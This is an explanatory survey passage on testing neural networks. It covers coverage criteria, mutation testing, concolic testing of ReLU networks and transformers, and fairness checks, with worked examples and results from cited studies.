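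The fall in "all five comply" is expected, because varied answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is the most informative. Varied answers should also be more likely to include an acceptable one, so when all five fail, the spec itself may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found principles that contradicted each other.

Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the spec differently. One judge, o3, was also among the models being judged. The judges may also make the same errors, so the percentages are better for choosing which requests people should read than for measuring how often the models break the rules.

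### Comparing two training programs

A fault in training software can make a model slightly worse without causing a visible error. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) looked for such faults by running the same training job on PyTorch and on numbat, a separate framework written in Zig. The job fine-tuned a 596-million-parameter language model on 168,574 medical questions and answers. Both programs followed the same detailed specification, so a large difference in results would point to a mistake in at least one of them.

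They first compared the programs on the untrained model's loss (its prediction error) on held-out text, then on the loaded weights, the exact text fed to the model, and the loss at 42 points during training. After they fixed the faults they found, the losses during training differed by 0.134% on average.

The work exposed 17 faults that the developers had missed while working with a single implementation. In the most damaging one, a program formatted conversations in a generic style instead of the one the model had originally learned, which changed the loss by 0.15. Fixing two arithmetic faults changed it by only 0.0003. Four other faults appeared only when Tran and Dang controlled numbat from additional programming languages that manage memory or parallel work differently.

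The second program took about as much computing time as the first, so the check roughly doubles the total. Matching losses do not prove that the two trained models behave alike, since different models can have the same average error. Tran and Dang also did not measure how much two runs of the same program differ when only the random seed changes, so there is no baseline for judging whether 0.134% is small.

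## Judging a test set by neuron coverage and by mutation

When a network passes all its tests, the network may be good or the tests may be weak. Testers have two main ways to judge the tests. Coverage criteria measure how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests exercise. Mutation testing plants small faults in copies of the network and counts how many of these faults the tests detect. Coverage depends only on neuron activity, so it needs no correct labels, whereas mutation testing usually requires the right output for each test.

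### Neuron coverage

The simplest criterion is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Pei and colleagues introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage, and DeepXplore uses it to vary its tests. For a test set T and a threshold t, the formula is:

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) / (number of neurons)

In a ReLU network the natural threshold is zero, so a neuron counts as covered once some test turns it on. In the example network, the single test (1, 0) turns on both neurons, so coverage is 100%. But that test belongs to only one of the four activation patterns, so it gives no information about f in the other three. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* about real networks, where a few training inputs can be enough to cover every neuron.

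A higher threshold makes the criterion harder to meet, but early work left open how to choose one. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured coverage in eight networks after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. On average, unmodified test images covered 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. Pei and colleagues found that the full set of 10,000 digit test images covered 57.7% of the neurons in one digit classifier and 83.6% in another. A coverage figure without its threshold, or a comparison of figures between two networks, is therefore of little use for judging the tests.

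### Boundary coverage

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron's output passed a threshold. A finer criterion, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage measures whether tests produce outputs outside the expected range, usually the range seen on the training data. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) distinguishes coverage of a network's "main functional area" from coverage of its "boundary area".

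Suppose the example network's training inputs filled the smaller square where x1 and x2 lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Both neurons then gave outputs between 0 and 1 during training. The test (1, 0) gives exactly 1 at each neuron, so it covers no boundary. The test (1, 0.5) raises the first neuron's output to 1.5, and (1, −0.5) does the same for the second. A ReLU never outputs less than 0, so no test set can reach 100% here on a version of the criterion that also counts the lower boundary.

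A test set of ordinary inputs tends to score well on section coverage and badly on boundary coverage, and a set of extreme inputs may do the opposite, so the two scores reflect the kind of tests in a set more than its quality.

### Sign-sign coverage

Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter rule from avionics, where guidance for the most critical software uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under this rule, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Their example is the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4":

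| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 alone make each condition, and the decision, true in one test and false in the other. MC/DC also requires tests that show each condition can change the decision on its own. Tests 2 and 3 show this for "a > 3", because they differ only in that condition and give different decisions. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for "b = 0", and tests 1 and 4 for "c ≠ 4".

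In sign-sign coverage, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Two tests cover the pair if, between them:

- the earlier neuron switches between on and off;
- no other neuron in its layer switches;
- the later neuron switches.

This sets many more targets than neuron coverage does. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons but 12,500 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, and each pair needs two suitable tests. A constraint solver is well suited to finding such tests.

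Sign-sign coverage imitates MC/DC imperfectly, because a neuron's value can change a great deal without the neuron switching on or off. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, the tests are (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). From the first to the second, the chosen neuron's sum falls from 0.4 to −1 and the later neuron's falls from 0.8 to −14, so both turn off. The other two neurons in the earlier layer do not switch, so the pair counts as covered. But one of those two rises from 0 to 2, and the later neuron gives it a weight of −7, which accounts for the entire −14. If the chosen neuron had turned off and the others had kept their values, the later sum would have been 0, which counts as on. The pair therefore counts as covered even though a different neuron turned the later one off. Sun and colleagues add three criteria that deal with changes in value, but these do not alter what sign-sign coverage counts.

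### A criterion without thresholds

Yuan and colleagues published the NLC criterion in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how strongly they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did.

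Yuan and colleagues addressed this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Starting with 10 and −10 gives a final score of 100, because the other two tests are ignored, while starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot read it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Criteria that count discrete targets avoid these problems, but someone has to choose the thresholds.

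### Whether coverage predicts faults

The argument for neuron coverage is an analogy with code coverage. Code that no test runs may hide a bug, so perhaps neurons that no test activates do too. Early studies supported this by showing that coverage-guided tools found many failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, occur throughout the space that these criteria divide. The tools were already searching for such inputs, so they probably found failures because of that search rather than because of coverage.

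Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link directly. They ran two standard attack algorithms, which alter images until a network errs, on sets of 100 images. To raise coverage, they added a term to the attacks' objective that pushes the neurons in a layer towards equal activation. They produced 2,095 test sets by varying the weight of this term and other settings. For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and each of three qualities of a test set, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

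| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the network err | 2 | 33 |
| Looks natural | 1 | 44 |
| Draws an even mix of predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

The two strong correlations between coverage and errors both came from the same digit classifier under the same attack. For the other networks, higher coverage was associated with more errors in some settings and fewer in others.

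Part of the negative relationship comes from the experiment's design. An attack that must also raise coverage has two goals, and pursuing one can make it less successful at the other. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the coverage term and 35% of the time when its weight was greatest. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against making coverage the goal of a search, but weaker evidence about test sets that nobody has optimised for coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise warn against making coverage the goal, and they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

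Other work has mostly reinforced the doubts. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with ordinary gradient-based attacks, and retraining on the generated examples with existing adversarial training. The results led them to doubt the value of coverage-driven testing, and a replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), supported their doubts.

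Kim and colleagues question how these studies judge coverage. Most studies count adversarial examples as the faults, although a coding error or a badly chosen training setting is a fault too. A test set made up only of adversarial examples would expose many failures but leave most ordinary behaviour untested. A good coverage criterion should give that set a low score, so a weak correlation with adversarial failures does not by itself show that a criterion is bad. It does mean that high coverage cannot replace evidence that a test set finds faults.

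Some newer measures do better. *TEASMA* (2023) reports that two of them, distance-based surprise coverage and input domain coverage, can be used to predict accurately how many faults a test set detects. Distance-based surprise coverage compares the network's activations on each test with those on the training data. Input domain coverage uses a separate generative model to describe each input by a short list of features, then counts the combinations of features that the tests include, without using the network's neurons.

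Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, published between 2017 and 2025, and still list the connection between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Low neuron coverage may be useful for spotting that the tests leave part of a network idle, but high coverage shows only that the tests activated the covered neurons.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing asks more of a test set, because the tests must notice a change in the output. For ordinary software, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault such as a plus sign changed to a minus. These copies are the mutants. The tester runs the tests that the original passes on every mutant. If some test gives a different result, the tests "kill" the mutant, and otherwise it survives. The basic mutation score is:

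mutation score = (mutants killed) / (mutants made)

Changing the second neuron's weight on x2 from −1 to +1 makes a mutant of the example network. Both neurons now compute ReLU(x1 + x2), so the mutant outputs 2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

| Test | Original | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | survives |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | killed |

The test (1, 0) covers both neurons, but neither it nor any other test with x2 = 0 can detect the fault, because the weight on x2 then makes no difference. The mutant's survival shows that the test set needs a test in which x2 matters. At (1, −0.5) the original raises the alarm and the mutant does not, so even a tester who sees only the alarm would also notice the fault.

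Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, compute the same function as the original network, so no test can kill them. Exchanging the two neurons of the example network produces one, because f adds their outputs and so stays the same. Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) point out in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* that the traditional score excludes equivalent mutants. Otherwise even a perfect test set would score below 100%.

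### Mutants of a trained network

A fault can enter a neural network before or after training:

| What changes | Examples of mutation operators | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | wrong labels, missing examples, added noise | DeepMutation, DeepCrime |
| Training program | lower learning rate, different loss function, missing activation function | mainly DeepCrime |
| Trained network | noise added to weights, shuffled weights, a blocked neuron, two neurons exchanged | DeepMutation, DeepMutation++, MuFF |

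A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of fault. Operators that change the training data or training program require training each mutant from scratch, while those that edit the trained weights take only seconds.

In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed operators for both stages. They found the basic mutation score unhelpful because a large test set kills nearly every mutant. In the example network, the mutant and the original disagree about the alarm on about 18% of the square, so ten random tests have roughly an 86% chance of killing the mutant. A test set of 10,000 images will almost always contain at least one that a mutant gets wrong.

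DeepMutation's score therefore asks how many classes are affected. A test kills class c of a mutant if the original correctly puts the test in c and the mutant does not. With M as the set of mutants and C as the set of classes, the score is:

score(T, M) = (sum over all mutants m of the number of classes of m that T kills) / (|M| × |C|)

If the tests kill all ten classes of one mutant of a digit classifier and three classes of another, the score is 13/20, or 65%. Ma and colleagues also discard mutants with very high error rates because they would make any test set look good. DeepMutation++, a successor that extends the editing operators to recurrent networks, scores tests in the same way.

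### Killing by a statistical test

Training involves chance, so two networks trained by the same program on the same data will differ slightly. If a mutant misclassifies an image that the original classified correctly, the cause may be the planted fault or just a different random start. DeepCrime, a tool with 24 operators drawn from studies of real faults, handles this by training both versions repeatedly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, describe a standard arrangement of 20 training runs for each. A test set T kills a mutant M of the original O if both of these conditions hold:

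effect size(A_M(T), A_O(T)) ≥ β and p-value(A_M(T), A_O(T)) < α

Here A_M(T) and A_O(T) are the two lists of accuracies on T. The effect size measures how far apart the lists are, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the fault made no difference. The tester chooses β and α in advance. Under this definition a whole test set kills a mutant, whereas in DeepMutation a single image can.

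Most DeepCrime operators have settings, such as the percentage of training examples that receive noise. Let K(T) be the settings of an operator that T kills. The operator's score is:

MS = |K(test set) ∩ K(training set)| / |K(training set)|

The training data appear in the denominator because a network should be most sensitive to damage on the examples it learned from. If even the training data do not reveal a fault, the mutant is probably equivalent to the original network. Suppose the training data reveal noise once it affects 30% of the examples, but the test set reveals it only from 50%. The training data then kill mutants over a range of 70 percentage points and the test set over 50, so the score is about 0.71.

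### Unstable mutants and MuFF

Editing trained weights avoids retraining, but the results still vary because most operators pick weights or neurons at random. Kim and colleagues made two mutants of the same digit classifier with an operator that inverts neurons' activations, and the mutants' accuracy differed by 44 percentage points. They also made 20 mutants of one classifier with each operator. For 99.97% of the training images, some of the 20 activation-inverting mutants were right and others wrong. This happened for 0.28% of the images when the operator added random noise to the weights. It never happened with an operator that removes layers, because the only layers that operator could remove were dropout layers, which do nothing after training. A mutation score from one mutant of each kind may therefore depend mostly on chance.

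Kim and colleagues' tool MuFF also edits trained weights, but more gently. It multiplies selected weights by (1 − λ), where λ lies between 0 and 1, so they shrink without changing sign. It makes copies of each mutant until their average accuracy stabilises, and discards the mutant if 100 copies are not enough. It then uses binary search to search for the smallest λ whose effect is still detectable on the training data, since the resulting mutants should be the hardest to kill.

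To compare tools, Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity, meaning how much the score drops when a weak test set replaces the full one:

sensitivity = (MS on the full test set − MS on the weak test set) / MS on the full test set

For classifiers, the weak set keeps only inputs on which the network is confident. A mutant killed by both sets cannot help a tester tell good tests from bad ones. The table gives each tool's average sensitivity and the time to generate one mutant.

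| Task | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime | MuFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20%, 13 s | 85%, 1,212 s | 100%, 204 s |
| Speaker recognition | 7%, 19 s | 47%, 18,549 s | 92%, 255 s |
| Eye gaze | 1%, 14 s | 26%, 22,445 s | 29%, 170 s |
| Steering a car | 40%, 44 s | 50%, 39,976 s | 89%, 726 s |

MuFF's mutants separate the two test sets best in all four tasks, though the averages are rough. DeepCrime's 50% for steering averages four operators, two at 0% and two at 100%. Kim and colleagues also recorded a sensitivity of 100% by convention whenever the weak set produced no usable mutants. Sensitive mutants are also not necessarily realistic. The activations of MuFF's mutants differ clearly from those of DeepCrime's, and programmers don't shrink 5% of the weights by mistake.

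### The cost of mutants and ways to reduce it

Retraining takes up most of the computing time for realistic mutants. *TEASMA* compared the two approaches on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. Mutation analysis took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime, more than 150 times as long, according to *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026). The ratio will vary with the network and the operators. Testing the mutants can also be slow. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites an experiment with nearly 5,000 mutants and 10,000 test inputs, where the roughly 50 million runs took three weeks on a powerful server.

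Testers can save time by grouping similar mutants, testing one from each group and assuming that the rest behave the same. Lyons and Ghanbari grouped mutants by the location and values of the changed weights, which cut the time by 35% on average, with an error of about 2% in the mutation score. They also tried grouping similar neurons and mutating each group as a unit, which produces fewer mutants. That saved 70% of the time but shifted the score by 27% on average, which is too much for a tester who wants to know the score itself.

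In *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025) group mutants by behaviour instead. They run each mutant on a tiny sample of the test data, sometimes only 0.1%, and use a Fourier transform to turn its outputs into a signature. Mutants with similar signatures share one full test. The method cut testing time by 28%, with an average error of 0.72%. Picking mutants at random was faster but gave nearly 12 times the error. The method can also speed up the testing of DeepCrime's mutants, but DeepCrime must still train every mutant first.

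Selective mutation also reduces training by leaving out operator settings that seldom produce useful mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski chose settings using three collections of real faults and tried them on a fourth. This cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. Since they train each mutant five times, this avoids more than 13,000 training runs. The remaining mutants were about as hard to kill and as realistic as the full set.

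### Which mutants resemble real faults

A mutant is a useful stand-in for a real fault if the same tests detect both. To measure this, Ahmed and Makedonski take a real faulty program and its corrected version, make mutants of the corrected one, and train everything several times. The killing probability KP(t) of a test input t is the share of training runs in which the corrected network classifies t correctly and the faulty network, or the mutant, does not. The similarity between a mutant m and a real fault r is:

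similarity(m, r) = (sum over t of the smaller of KP_m(t) and KP_r(t)) / (sum over t of the larger of the two)

Suppose the real fault makes the network fail always on input A and half the time on input B, while the mutant makes it fail half the time on A and always on a third input, C. If we take the smaller of the two failure rates for each input, they add up to 0.5. The larger ones add up to 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the similarity is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2.

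Real mutants often do no better than this. For most DeepCrime operators, the median similarity to the real fault was between about 0.15 and 0.30, although some settings gave mutants above 0.6 and a few came close to 1. Mutants that were hard to kill were not consistently more or less realistic than the others, so a tester cannot get realistic mutants by selecting hard ones, or the reverse.

In a December 2025 study, Ahmed and colleagues found that DeepCrime's mutants were significantly more similar to real faults than those of DeepMutation++. Ma and colleagues designed DeepMutation's operators only to measure the quality of test data, not to imitate human mistakes.

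### Predicting the effect of retraining

Testers thus have to choose between mutants that take little computation to make and mutants that are realistic. Ahmed and colleagues developed TensorMutation to avoid this choice by predicting how retraining with a fault would change the weights. They used DeepCrime to build 25,252 pairs of original networks and mutants, with 11 mutation operators and 71 training programs. Both networks in a pair started from the same random seed, so each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. They then trained a graph neural network to predict, from the original's neurons and connections, how a requested fault would change each weight. It produces a mutant of a new trained network without retraining.

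The predictions are only partly accurate. On nine programs kept out of the training data, the predicted mutants had a median behavioural similarity of 0.232 to the corresponding DeepCrime mutants. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues changed the weights by the same total amount in random directions, which gave a median similarity of 0.126. But TensorMutation beat the control on only five of the nine programs, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.652). The median error in the predicted weight changes was 1.03, on a scale where predicting no change gives 1.

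They also compared the mutants with real faults in 12 programs. The p-values in the table are corrected for three comparisons.

| Method | Median similarity to the real fault | Programs where TensorMutation was higher / lower / equal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 | – | – |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 | 8 / 2 / 2 | 0.322 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.117 | 9 / 1 / 2 | 0.168 |
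| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 | 9 / 1 / 2 | 0.018 |

Only TensorMutation's advantage over DeepMutation++ is significant. Twelve programs are too few to show whether TensorMutation beats DeepCrime, the tool it learned from, or whether the two are equally realistic. Two of the 12 also had nearly useless test sets, and every method scored zero on them.

The random control did surprisingly well, which suggests that severity explains much of the similarity. If a real fault breaks thousands of inputs and a mutant breaks only a handful, the two sets cannot overlap much, whichever inputs the mutant breaks. Ahmed and colleagues analysed severity in five programs from one collection. In four of them, the real fault did roughly 4 to 120 times as much damage as DeepCrime's mutants. TensorMutation's mutants tend to be somewhat more severe than DeepCrime's. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that people mostly notice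 and report severe faults, in which case the benchmark may favour severe mutants. So far they have tried the method only on simple fully connected classifiers.

### What a high mutation score supports

A high mutation score shows that the tests detect the faults the tester planted. It supports the claim that they would also detect real faults only to the extent that the mutants resemble real faults. *TEASMA* found that mutation scores from edited networks accurately predicted how many faults a test set detects, which is some evidence for that claim. The prediction can succeed even when individual mutants are unrealistic, as long as the score rises and falls with fault detection.

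A perfect mutation score does not show that the network is correct. DeepMutation keeps only the tests that the original network passes, and Ahmed and colleagues also ignore inputs that the original gets wrong. A test set can therefore have a mutation score of 100% even if the network misclassifies 30% of its images.

Likewise, in the example network, the test (1, −0.5) kills the mutant only if 2 is the correct output for that input. If the requirement is that f never exceeds 1.5, the original network fails this test, and a mutation tool would discard the test before comparing any mutants with the original.

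## Steering tests with a constraint solver: concolic testing

A coverage criterion sets targets, such as "turn on this neuron", but does not supply inputs that reach them. Random inputs may never reach them, and a gradient search can get stuck because small changes to the input usually leave an "off" neuron's output at zero, which gives the search no direction. Concolic testing instead uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints or shows that none exist.

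The method comes from testing ordinary software. Suppose a program crashes when 3·x + 7 equals 1000. A random 32-bit integer has about one chance in four billion of triggering the crash. A concolic tester runs the program on any value, say 5, and tracks each number and the formula that produced it. It records that this run took the "not equal" branch, uses the solver to find an x that leads to the other branch, 331, and runs the program again with that value.

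Most programs have many branches, so the tester works in a loop:

1. Run the program on a concrete input and record the path condition, which is the list of constraints that made the run take the branches it took.
2. Pick a branch. Keep the constraints that came before it, negate its own constraint and drop the rest.
3. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies the new list. If there is none, pick another branch.
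4. Run the program on the new input and repeat.

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) treats a ReLU network as such a program. Each neuron becomes an "if" statement that returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A path through the program is an activation pattern, and the path condition is a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron. Finding an input that follows a given path is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can do this quickly.

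### The loop on the example network

The seed (−0.5, 0) leaves both neurons of the example network off, so its path condition is x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 − x2 < 0. Negating the second constraint gives a query for the pattern "off, on". Negating the first leaves only x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and a run on the solver's answer shows which of the remaining patterns it follows. A few rounds might produce these tests:

| Pattern | Constraints, within the square | Test | f |
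|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | x1 + x2 < 0, x1 − x2 < 0 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 |
| off, on | x1 + x2 < 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| on, off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 < 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| on, on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The four tests cover every path, but none of them reaches the region where f exceeds 1.5, which is about 14% of the square. To find a failure, the tester has to add the negated property, f > 1.5, to the query. With both neurons on, f equals 2·x1, so this constraint requires x1 > 0.75, and the solver might return (0.8, 0), where f = 1.6.

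DeepCheck, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues, sends this kind of query. It keeps the activation pattern of an image, lets one or two pixels vary, and uses the solver to search for values that change the label. They tried it on one image of each digit, using a small classifier with 92% accuracy. Every image had at least one pixel, out of 784, that could change the label by itself, and one image had 47 such pixels.

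Because the network is linear within a pattern, DeepCheck can also calculate exactly how much each pixel contributes to the winning score and try the most important pixels first. For an image of a 3, only one pixel could change the label. A scan from the top left corner reached it on the 346th attempt, while the ranking put it 21st. However, DeepCheck misses any label change that requires a neuron to switch on or off.

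### DeepConcolic

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) presented DeepConcolic, the first concolic tester for neural networks, in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. It looks for new activation patterns, then checks the labels. It writes each requirement, such as "some input turns on neuron n", as a formula, so one program can handle neuron, sign-sign and boundary coverage. It also handles Lipschitz coverage, which requires two inputs in a small region whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs.

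DeepConcolic first runs the existing tests to find the requirement that looks easiest to meet. For neuron coverage, it picks the inactive neuron whose sum came closest to zero, and the test that produced that sum. Sums in one layer may be ten times as large as in another, so it rescales each layer's sums before comparing them.

It then builds a linear program around the chosen test t. The variables are the new input and the sum and output of each neuron. Neurons in earlier layers must stay on or off as they were for t, while the chosen neuron must switch. The solution is the input closest to t that meets these constraints. If no input does, the neuron may still turn on with a different pattern in the earlier layers.

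In the example network, the nearest input to (−0.5, 0) that turns on the first neuron is (−0.25, 0.25), with distance measured as the largest change to either input. The nearest that turns on the second neuron is (−0.25, −0.25). These two tests reach 100% neuron coverage, and f is 0 on both. Picking the nearest input keeps tests realistic, but it also tends to produce tests where a neuron has only just switched on and barely affects the output.

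A new test is valid only if it lies within a set distance of an image whose correct label is known. At the end, DeepConcolic compares the network's label for each test with the network's label for the nearest such image. If the two labels differ, the test counts as an adversarial example, on the assumption that such a small change should not affect the label.

The table gives neuron coverage results for two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection.

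| Network | Change allowed | Neuron coverage | Adversarial examples among tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 97.60% | 13.93% |
| Digits | up to 100 pixels | 95.91% | 0.53% |
| Photographs | every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 84.98% | 0.79% |
| Photographs | up to 100 pixels | 98.63% | 5.59% |

On the digits, coverage hardly differs between the two settings, but the share of adversarial examples differs by a factor of 26. The solver is good at reaching neurons, and reaching neurons is a poor guide to finding failures. (For changes to a limited number of pixels, distance is not linear, so DeepConcolic used a general optimiser instead of a linear program.)

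DeepXplore, the gradient-based tool, covered 78–83% of the neurons in the same networks. It finished in seconds, whereas Sun and colleagues allowed DeepConcolic up to 12 hours. DeepConcolic had a clearer advantage in finding sharp changes in the network's values. For one digit image, the highest ratio of change among a million random pairs of nearby inputs was 3.23. DeepConcolic found a ratio of 10.38, again using an optimiser rather than a linear program.

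### Making a transformer readable to a solver

PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, is not limited to ReLU networks. It replaces each chosen input with a number and a formula, and updates both at every step of the calculation. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) extended it to several other kinds of network.

Their worked example is a small recurrent network that uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Tanh is smooth, but the Python code that computes it contains branches, such as a check for whether the input is at least 3. Solving the first branch in the queue moved the free input from −0.8 to −10.28 but did not change the predicted class. Many branches in such a program come from how someone coded the arithmetic, so a tester can spend a lot of solver time on branches that have little to do with the network's decision.

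Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, applied PyCT to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer uses attention, which scores how relevant each part of the input is to every other part. A function called softmax then turns each row of scores s into weights that add up to 1. If m is the largest score in the row, the weight of entry u is:

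exp(s_u − m) / (sum over all entries v of exp(s_v − m))

Standard libraries compute this in bulk, which hides the individual steps from PyCT. Hong and colleagues therefore rewrote attention in plain Python, with lists, loops and ordinary "if" statements. Most of the branches in attention come from the loop that finds m by comparing scores one at a time. Their solver encoding does not support exponentials, so PyCT replaces the formula inside each exponential with its current numerical value. As a result, the solver works on an approximation of the transformer.

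In their toy example, the input is the pair (2, 1) and the first number, v, is free. In the second row of attention scores, the model compares 6v + 6 with 12 (leaving out a common factor). At v = 2 the first score is larger, so PyCT queues the opposite case, 12 > 6v + 6, which requires v < 1. The solver returns v = −3, and running the model on (−3, 1) changes the label from 9 to 8. Attention multiplies input values together, so the constraints are no longer always linear and a linear program is not enough. In the first row, for example, the model compares 6v + 6 with 3v² + 6v + 3.

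### Solver against black-box search

Hong and colleagues tested five image classifiers on the first 100 test images from CIFAR-10. Each attempt could change only one number in the input, within its normal range, and had a 900-second limit. They compared PyCT with differential evolution, which repeatedly mutates and combines candidate changes and uses only the model's outputs.

| Model | Parameters | Labels changed by black-box search | Labels changed by PyCT |
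|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |
| Total, out of 500 | | 75 | 300 |

PyCT succeeded in 236 cases where the black-box search failed, and the reverse happened in only 11. The difference is too large to be chance, but PyCT had access to the weights and the black-box search did not. A gradient-based attack, which also uses the weights, would have been a stronger comparison. Hong and colleagues also did not record the time spent calculating the scores that PyCT used to order its queries, so the times exclude it.

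A changed label is not always an error, because the models already misclassified some of the 100 images and a change could have corrected a mistake.

The largest of the transformers has under 400,000 parameters, while even the small language model that Tran and Dang trained has 596 million. PyCT could handle the larger image networks partly because only one input could vary, so each formula had a single variable. But an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels for each colour value, so a tester could more simply try them all. A solver is more useful when several inputs vary together, because there are soon too many combinations to try, but this experiment did not cover that case.

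### Which branch to try first

A single run can add hundreds of branches to the queue, so the order matters. Hong and colleagues ranked them with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. SHAP replaces some neurons' values with typical values from other inputs, then averages how much the output changes when a given neuron gets its own value back. The influence of a branch is the average over the neurons it affects. Since long paths take more solver time, the ranking also penalises length:

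priority = (1 − α)·log10(influence + 10^−12) − α·log10(path length + 1)

Only influence counts when α = 0, and only length when α = 1. The table shows the results on the two-layer transformer, this time with a limit of 1,800 seconds per image.

| Order | Labels changed, out of 100 | Median time (s) | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 56 | 467.7 | 746 |
| Influence only (α = 0) | 40 | 1,800.1 | 1,029 |
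| Mixed (α = 0.6) | 60 | 230.1 | 285 |
| Length only (α = 1) | 60 | 238.5 | 258 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the mixed order is best, and emphasise that it halves the median time compared with first in, first out. Most of this gain seems to come from preferring short paths, because trying short paths first does almost as well without SHAP, and ranking by SHAP alone does worse than no ranking.

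The solver itself clearly contributes. Random values for the same input number, which SHAP had selected, changed the label in only 1–5% of tests.

### Testing fairness with two copies of a network

Concolic testing can also search for discrimination, where a network gives different decisions to two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, age or sex. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, used PyCT to search for such pairs in 25 small classifiers. For each classifier, PyCT started from the data of up to 1,500 people and varied only the protected attribute.

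PyCT found counterexamples in 23 classifiers, and the verifier Fairify found them in 19. Their time limits differed. Fairify had a limit of 1,800 seconds, while some PyCT runs took many hours. For four of the classifiers, random sampling had estimated that a change of age affected 0% of people, yet PyCT found a real case in each. Finding one of these cases took ten hours and more than 147,000 queries that had no solution.

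Starting from particular people limits the search to them. Huang and colleagues' second tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network that share every input except the protected ones, so the solver can choose the person as well. It found counterexamples in 15 of 17 networks. It also found them in three networks retrained with other researchers' methods to be fairer, although the retraining had cut the sampled rate of discrimination from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%.

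### Confirmed failures and unexplored paths

PyCT runs the original model on each new input before reporting a changed label, so every reported change is real. This holds for the transformers too, even though the solver used an approximation. A bad approximation wastes time on inputs that don't change the label, but it cannot cause a false report.

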